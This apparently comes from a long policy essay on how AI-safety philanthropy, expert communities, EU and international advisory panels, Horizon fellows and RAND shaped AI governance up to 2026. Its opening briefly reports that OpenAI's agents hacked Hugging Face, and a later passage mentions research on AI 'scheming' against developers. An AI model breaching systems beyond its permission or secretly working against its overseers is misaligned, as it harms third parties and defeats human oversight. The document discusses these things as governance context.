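In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, one of which was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient had helped to start. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36 million the previous November. That grant is larger than SFF's total giving to AI in 2025, and more than three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

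Alexander Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood's would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right that neither a government nor a company would have paid for it at that scale in advance. Redwood could investigate OpenAI without relying on it for funding, but it still needed the company's invitation because philanthropic funding does not give investigators a right of access.

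Much more money may now come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a version of the same Associated Press story, values the pledged equity at $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to dedicate 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

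These are promises of shares, so their dollar value moves with the market. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, a Spear's article written before the listing, used a *Forbes* estimate of the founders' wealth to value the pledge at $86.8 billion. By the time of the listing, the pledge's value had risen by more than a quarter, though no one had promised to give a larger share.

In the best-known forecast for the whole sector, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, annual giving would be $37 billion, which Berger rounds to "$40-ish billion" and compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection and nobody has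 committed to it. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A philanthropy consultant who works with such donors told Spear's that he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI governance. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, but most effective altruists also care about global health or animals. More than 60 current and former employees have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate a tenth of their income, but the company employs about 5,300 people. Even one per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all the years up to about 2023. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts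 that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

### Who sets the agenda

A few donors can set a research agenda without telling anyone what to write. Programme staff fund the approaches they find promising, applicants propose more of what wins, and students train for the jobs that exist. After ten years, much of the field's agreement may come from who was able to stay in it, even if the consensus seems to have been reached independently. Campos and Schiff write that it is "difficult to overstate" the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which allowed the funder to express its strategy and ideology through training, conferences, fellowships and academic research. Its money has also supported fellows in Congress.

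Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies add a conflict of interest. Suppose a research organisation depends on donors whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares, and one of its researchers concludes that governments should stop companies from training larger models. If the share price fell by a tenth as a result, the founders' pledge would be worth $11 billion less. The researcher's director could notice this without anyone making a threat. If critics are right that regulation serves Anthropic, the donors could also have a financial interest in research that supports regulation. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Campos and Schiff had already warned that close ties to the industry might stop funders from supporting work that AI companies would see as hostile.

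Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Berger responds that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

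Coefficient has begun to make investments as well as grants. Manifund, a funding platform, reports that Coefficient donates these holdings to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies affected by its AI policy funding. The foundation says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Donating the holdings is a safeguard against Coefficient profiting from its own policy grants, but it does not address the larger problem that Coefficient may soon need to attract and keep donors who hold the same kind of shares.

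### How well the replies hold up

Open Philanthropy's database lists the recipient, focus area and amount of each published grant, which is more than many private donors disclose. Without such databases, nobody could have calculated the shares above. They also help readers spot possible conflicts of interest, though they do not remove them. Open Philanthropy's database does not show which applications failed or why, which is where a funder's influence on an agenda would be easiest to see. It is also incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* mentions non-public AI safety grants, of unknown total, from a donor that gave about $1 billion in 2025, a description that fits Coefficient.

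Another reply is, correctly, that grantees disagree with each other and with their funder. Critics in the field still object to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI because they believe it helped the company to speed up a dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought a say in its approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs services for the field, closed one of its main programmes because it feared it might be helping to accelerate AI. Open Philanthropy also helped to sustain MIRI, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants to halt advanced AI development until researchers find a technical solution. Karnofsky, however, has favoured using language models to automate safety research, which requires developers to keep building them.

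The money has not produced uniform opinions about strategy, but nearly everyone in these disputes agrees that extreme risk from AI deserves a large share of philanthropic money, and a person who doubted that would be unlikely to apply. Even on tactics, the range of opinion may be narrower than it looks. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that most of them share a strategy of opposing any federal law that would override state laws. He thinks donors who cared about safety but preferred a compromise would struggle to find anyone to fund. Leicht is not neutral, since he liked the compromise bill that those groups rejected, but his complaint does not depend on the bill's merits.

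The funders' best defence used to be that nobody else was paying. The *Overview* cites an estimate that the world spent only about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, and a donor who waited for others would have waited for years. In 2023, Open Philanthropy accounted for more than half of the money from the three main funds. Governments had begun to spend by then. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce, more than double Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year. But that money built capacity inside the state and was no substitute for organisations that could criticise it.

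By 2026 the defence was weaker. A late 2024 post on the EA Forum, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, still described gaps but predicted that new donors would fill most of them within a couple of years. Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and SFF plans to donate between $20 million and $40 million. Coefficient raised over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the previous year's total. The effect on AI may be small, though, because most of the $300 million that Coefficient had previously helped outside donors give went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

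*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit: Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy provided most of CSET's starting money, and an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backs the AI Safety Fund. Only Schmidt Sciences has no obvious connection to either the established EA-linked donors or the leading AI companies. FAR.AI would probably survive the loss of any one of the five, whereas many FTX Future Fund grantees were not in that position in 2022. But a project that both EA-linked and industry-linked donors disliked would have far fewer potential funders.

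## Expert communities and advisory panels

Grant funding does not ensure that ministers listen to researchers. The best-known theory of when they do comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who studied how states come to agree on technical problems such as ozone depletion. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) attributed much of this agreement to what he called epistemic communities.

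### Uncertainty and the demand for experts

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge policymakers need in that field. Its members can come from several disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the field's problems, standards for judging which claims are valid, and a policy project.

Haas argues that governments turn to specialists when they are unsure where their interests lie. In the ozone case, officials could not easily say what restrictions on a chemical were worth to their country, because the answer depended on atmospheric science and on what other states would do. A government in this position needs someone to explain how the process works and what each course of action would probably lead to, and has little use for raw data or guesses about its rivals' intentions. It therefore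 consults specialists and after a while delegates work to them. The specialists may tell officials directly where the national interest lies, or they may only point out which features of the problem matter and leave officials to draw the conclusion. If they also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of how those bodies work and can outlast the political conditions that allowed their appointment.

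Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concluded from this that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. To isolate the experts' effect, the contributors compared one country's policy over time, and compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. This is a serious attempt at the hardest grade of evidence, which requires showing whether the result would have differed without the experts. Few later researchers built on it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most had stuck to single case studies of groups of scientists.

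Haydn Belfield, then at CSER in Cambridge, applied the idea to AI in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He thought AI researchers were well placed to persuade because they had access to senior people in companies and governments, their subject was technical, and they had joined the debate early, while its terms were still open. He expected most of these advantages to last. In *Existential Risk* (2025), a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish concluded that the AI safety community had gained no lasting influence in either country, despite having many of the attributes Haas described. American officials were receptive under President Biden, until pressure to deregulate and to compete took over. Chinese officials supported ethical principles for AI but put national security and ideological conformity first. Kalish explains the lack of influence by the limit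 that Haas had set. But great-power rivalry is strongest in these two countries, so the result is a poor guide to Brussels or London.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, examined how the AI safety community produces knowledge. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), defines an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. A group can therefore qualify before any government has recognised its expertise.

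Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. They also looked at the careers service 80,000 Hours, and Ahmed has interviewed people in the field. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, summarises the paper as an analysis of four "core sites": career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

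Career advice brings people into the field. 80,000 Hours told its readers that the risk from AI was important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs where they could work on it, at employers from OpenAI to the British government. On the forums, newcomers can publish research that no journal has reviewed, and members build on each other's posts quickly because they believe time is short. Much of that urgency comes from forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. The research papers treat the risk as a technical problem, usually "alignment", which means getting an AI system to act on human values and testing that it still does so in varied circumstances. Prizes direct attention to what a funder wants to know. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the risk from AI. The fund was open to changing its mind,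 but the reward depended on what it found convincing.

Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. A student who joins a reading group can later find a career adviser, an audience and a grant without having to convince anyone who rejects the basic premises. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in public debate despite outside critics' objections.

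The paper identifies mechanisms but does not measure how many people pass through them, and its account of how people came to believe that AI is dangerous cannot settle whether it is. Most of the practices are not peculiar to AI safety, since economists also have job boards, unreviewed working papers and prizes. A less common feature is that members' factual claims about AI also give them their moral purpose, which makes the claims harder to give up. Ahmed criticises the field as well as studying it. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduced the special issue of the journal *First Monday* that carried her paper. The issue's editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. But Ahmed also told Overthink that most of her interviewees were earnest, that not all were effective altruists, and that some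 of their technical work was valuable, such as marking machine-written text so that people can detect it.

### A survey that set out to find consensus

Haas expected governments to turn to experts who already agreed. In 2023 GovAI tried to find out how far experts on advanced AI agreed, and to make the answer useful to people who write standards. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk. They used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "labs" to mean the companies trying to build such systems, plus Microsoft and Meta.

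In Schuett and colleagues' simple model of how a practice becomes law, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators then codify the standards. The team mainly wanted the survey to help best practices emerge faster, but also hoped it would inform NIST's framework, ISO's work and the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

To choose whom to survey, the researchers picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and jobs, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing. They invited 92 people, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The comparison between sectors covered 25 respondents from AGI labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society.

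Respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of which were optional, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. The statements came from what companies already did or planned to do, published proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues.

All but one of the practices had majority support. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents supported a given practice and 4.6 per cent opposed it, and the mean rating was 1.39. Seven practices had the support of 98 per cent, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The published percentages imply that the practice without a majority was labs notifying each other before deploying powerful models. On that proposal, 29 per cent were neutral,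 16 per cent did not know and 13 per cent disagreed, which leaves 42 per cent in favour.

About 50 of the 92 people invited to take the survey supported third-party audits, so audits would have had the support of just over half even if all 41 non-respondents had objected. The choice of whom to invite had a larger effect than the missing replies. Seven GovAI researchers drew up the list, and they concede that it probably favoured people they knew. It also leaned heavily towards people who had worked on AGI safety and governance, so a researcher who thought AGI was the wrong thing to worry about was unlikely to be on it. The list included few engineers from aviation or nuclear power, whom Schuett and colleagues recommend including next time. Near-unanimity in such a group shows that the field had a common programme by May 2023, but it gives little indication of how much support the programme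 would have among experts at large.

The abstract wording also made agreement easy. Respondents could agree that labs should commission audits without settling who the auditor is, what the auditor may see or who reads the report, the kind of details that standards committees usually argue over. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the wording had raised the scores, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could fill in the details later.

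Lab staff were the most supportive, with a mean rating of 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The difference was statistically significant, but the test pooled all the ratings and treated them as separate observations, although one person's answers to fifty similar questions are hardly independent. Lab staff were less supportive than others of some of the more demanding proposals. They gave 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, against 1.5 from academics, and 1.4 to pausing development when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, against 1.9 from everyone else. Neither difference was significant, and lab staff were also more supportive than the others of letting rival labs scrutinise their work, so these results are weak evidence that lab staff were less willing to support rules that would constrain them.

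The survey is most useful as a record of what people working at AI developers were willing to endorse. Almost everyone in the sample supported outside audits, and about half of the sample worked at developers, so an official could cite the survey when a developer later objected to such audits in principle.

### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Surveying a different group might have produced a different programme. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics concentrate on harms that already occur, such as discrimination by hiring software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a paper by Roytburg and Miller for a 2026 conference, measures how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together.

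Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Each paper's score is its safety keywords as a share of all its matching keywords, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Roytburg and Miller then classified each author by combining the scores of their papers.

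Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people of the same type. If a network had ten links, four between safety researchers, four between ethics researchers and two between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, its homophily would be 80 per cent. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, homophily was 83.1 per cent, which Roytburg and Miller take as the clearest evidence of a split between the two groups.

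Roytburg and Miller's finding that co-authors tend to have the same label is weaker evidence of a preference for their own kind than it looks. Two people who write a safety paper together both receive a safety score from it, so they will tend to share a label even if neither has such a preference. Roytburg and Miller checked the result by shuffling the labels at random and by rewiring the links, but both procedures break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so they cannot remove the problem. In the same data, 51 per cent of these authors were mixed, meaning that their papers contained both kinds of keyword.

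On average, a safety researcher can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent if the field labels were random. The gap is real but modest. Links between the fields also depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. However, the figure is still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is probably typical of co-authorship in AI research and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

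The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears first. If people who publish only there are more isolated than those who present at conferences, the true separation is wider than measured. The study covers hardly any of the governance research by organisations like GovAI, which rarely appears at machine-learning conferences.

### The argument over insularity

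Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that isolation has made AI safety research worse. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, so this criticism comes from within the funding network. Researchers who thought universities were too slow built a parallel system with its own training programmes, funders and forums. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual places. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper or were too busy. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

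Transformer gives two examples of the possible harm. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, ignore the academic literature and reinvent its methods. Other academics compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the study of ape language fifty years ago, when committed researchers read too much into their animals' behaviour. These academics do not dismiss the risk, but they worry that a close-knit group of authors who already expect AI to go rogue will be too quick to see it happening.

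Defenders mainly argue that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT, and researchers in every branch of machine learning now post papers before peer review. These points justify bypassing slow journals, but they do not explain why a fast-moving field should lack outside checks of its own.

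*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded all the papers himself. He had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so the result cannot show that alignment researchers do worse than other AI researchers. He also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, that funders and conferences could adopt, and argues that a field whose mistakes might be catastrophic should hold itself to stricter standards than the rest of AI.

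The isolation is only partial. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps collaboration in AI safety and finds that people with mixed credentials connect the universities with the companies. Governance researchers also face a check that technical researchers can avoid, because to have any effect they must eventually present their work to officials, companies and campaigners who do not share their premises. Advisory panels are one place where this happens, if their organisers appoint or consult people who disagree.

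### The chairs of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act gave the Commission's AI Office the job of organising a code of practice for general-purpose models, and the office asked outside experts to lead the drafting. It looked for expertise, time to do the work, independence from AI companies, and a balance of gender and geography. On 30 September 2024 it named 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Three of the groups dealt with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

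| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante); Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative); Alexander Zacherl (independent designer) |
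| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center); Nitarshan Rajkumar (University of Cambridge) |
| Developers' internal governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (GovAI); Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

Anderljung had the clearest tie to effective altruism, through his employer. He also co-wrote the 2023 survey. Bengio had EA-linked funders. Open Philanthropy gave his institute, Mila, $2.4 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and FLI were also among the first backers of LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025 while the Code was still in draft. Privitera's think tank in Berlin and Ziosi's centre at Oxford work on many of the same questions as GovAI, which is only a weak tie.

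Of the other nine, Zacherl worked for himself and the rest worked for universities or research institutes with no particular connection to the movement. Open Philanthropy has funded AI research at Stanford, but a grant to one laboratory there is hardly evidence that Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had ties to the movement. Rajkumar and Zacherl had both worked on AI safety for the British government. The few leaders who did have ties all led groups on systemic risk, not the work on copyright and transparency.

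The roughly 1,000 participants included model developers, other companies, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in online meetings, and the chairs then decided what to change. The process gave outsiders less power than ISO's does, because no national bodies voted on the draft and the chairs did not have to answer every comment. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

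In October 2024 several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act questioned how the AI Office had chosen the chairs and why some came from outside the EU. In March 2025 a group of the Act's negotiators objected to the Code's third draft, which made much of the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They called it undemocratic for a code to narrow a law legislators had already agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society groups competed for attention in crowded online meetings. Some developers thought the chairs had asked too much of them. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of these complaints was mainly about effective altruism.

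### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and about ways to reduce the risks, but it does not recommend policies. It began at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

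Governments advise on the International AI Safety Report but cannot veto its content. For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which commented on the drafts, but the writers decided what the report said. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers can therefore be franker and publish faster, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it.

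That edition had 96 expert contributors. Privitera was its lead writer, so he and Bengio were working on the report while leading one of the Code's working groups. The writing team included Mantas Mazeika of CAIS, which has strong ties to EA funding, but also Bommasani and the computer scientist Deborah Raji. Raji is known for arguing that people too readily assume AI systems work as advertised, and Ahmed cites her in arguing against the AI safety community. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who signed FLI's call for a pause, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims that AI could cause human extinction.

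Such a varied group could not agree on every point, so the writers describe the disagreement. On loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, they report that some experts find it implausible, others think it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. This is more honest than a negotiated compromise, but a minister cannot tell from it how many experts hold each view or how good their reasons are. The GovAI survey, by contrast, gave precise percentages, but for a group that its researchers had picked.

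### From membership to text

A panel's membership list is good evidence of who had the chance to shape a document and who did not. If nobody on the panel knows copyright law, the section on copyright will probably be poor. But the list cannot show why a particular sentence is in the document.

The first draft of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks for developers to assess. The third draft moved it to a secondary list but kept loss of control on the main one. The same 13 people led the work on both drafts, so the panel's composition, including how many of its members research existential risk, cannot by itself explain the change. Something else must have happened between the drafts, such as pressure from developers or a narrower reading of the Act. Legislators had already mentioned loss of control in the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before the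 articles, so the concern did not originate with the chairs.

The link between GovAI's survey and the Code is closer but still inconclusive. Schuett and colleagues had recommended tests for dangerous capabilities and stronger internal risk management, and one of them then helped to lead the group on developers' internal governance. The Code contains similar measures, but its drafters could have taken them directly from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because the survey based many of its statements on what those companies already did or planned.

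Roytburg and Miller argue that major international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness, because each research community passes its own priorities on to policymakers. However, the edition they cite, from January 2025, has sections on bias, privacy, labour markets and copyright. To show neglect, one would have to compare the space and care it gives each subject with the strength of the evidence on that subject, and a co-authorship network contains no information about either.

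## Fellows, advisers and staff in government

Advisory panel members comment on a draft and then return to their own jobs, but others from the same research community work inside government, either as ordinary employees or as fellows paid by charities. They see drafts earlier than panel members do and can answer a senator's question the same afternoon, but most of their work leaves no public record.

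### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the fellowship that has drawn the most attention. It selects and trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology. It then helps them find a one- or two-year placement in a congressional office, a federal department or a think tank, according to a Chronicle of Philanthropy article published when Horizon was a year old. Horizon pays the fellows while they work for their hosts. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, puts the pay at $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus money for health care and moving.

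Horizon's founders first ran the scheme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly. Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in the first class. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the funder had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022, or just under $200,000 each if the money covered only those 15. By the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting for 2027, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentioned more than 100 fellows and alumni. A year earlier, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, had put the number at more than 85. Binghamton is a state university with no particular tie to effective altruism, so Horizon recruits both inside and outside the movement.

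In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were close to the main negotiations over AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current or former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

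Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress about technology. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time.

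Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated it.

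The denial of screening does not fit easily with a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview, so the preference concerned subject matter rather than belief. Even so, such a preference affects which problems a senator's new technology adviser thinks are urgent.

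Horizon's website names its fellows and their hosts, but its funding is harder to trace. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

The evidence for Horizon's influence on law is therefore mostly that its fellows worked close to lawmaking. Politico did not trace a clause of any bill to a fellow. The effect on careers may be larger. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, found that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge also considered it too early to judge the programme's effect on careers, and people who apply for such a fellowship usually want such a career already. Supporters and critics agree that offices accept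 the help because Washington has too few staff who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under Section 4, NIST had to develop safety standards, and developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation had to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

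RAND, which helped with the order, is one of America's oldest think tanks and did not grow out of effective altruism. Its ties to the movement come from its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and from money Open Philanthropy gave him to spend at his discretion. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House after leaving CSET. In September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic, and by 2024 he sat on Horizon's board.

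The first gift to RAND, in April 2023, was $5.5 million for a policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In May, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, bringing the year's total to $26 million. The October money probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting.

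Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024 and later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A further $2.5 million followed in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House with Matheny, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told the members it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. On 19 September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI.

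Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had also helped to write the order. The fullest public account comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, in a letter (2024) demanding documents from Matheny. Cruz wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help in drafting it. He summarised Politico as reporting that RAND's senior information scientist and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesman described a smaller role, making initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), also summarising the Politico report, says RAND drafted "the final documents", which is more than RAND itself described.

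RAND's proximity to the order is beyond dispute, but the evidence of matching text is weaker. Cruz claimed that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to the Senate, but his letter cites the two documents without comparing their wording. Alstott also testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already advising the White House by then, the testimony may have repeated ideas from a draft that several people had shaped.

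The evidence of a drafting role is much stronger than usual, because RAND admits to having one and disputes only its size. Without the drafts, nobody outside can tell which sentences came from RAND, and there is no good evidence that the order would have been very different without its involvement. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models before release. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was already advising Biden on AI, so some of the same ideas could have reached the White House without RAND. RAND probably affected the details of section 4, but it clearly did not get everything its staff wanted, since the order required reports where Alstott's April proposal had called for licences.

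Hiday said that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He added that the Open Philanthropy money had not affected RAND's recommendations and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. These assurances address the possibility that a donor dictated a result, but they matter less if the donor chose Matheny because it already liked his work, as Good Ventures' grant page suggests. Because Matheny could spend the gift at his discretion, the donor had little control over individual projects, but one person could decide which projects to begin.

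*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, described a wave of concern among some of RAND's staff about the organisation's ties to this network.

### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

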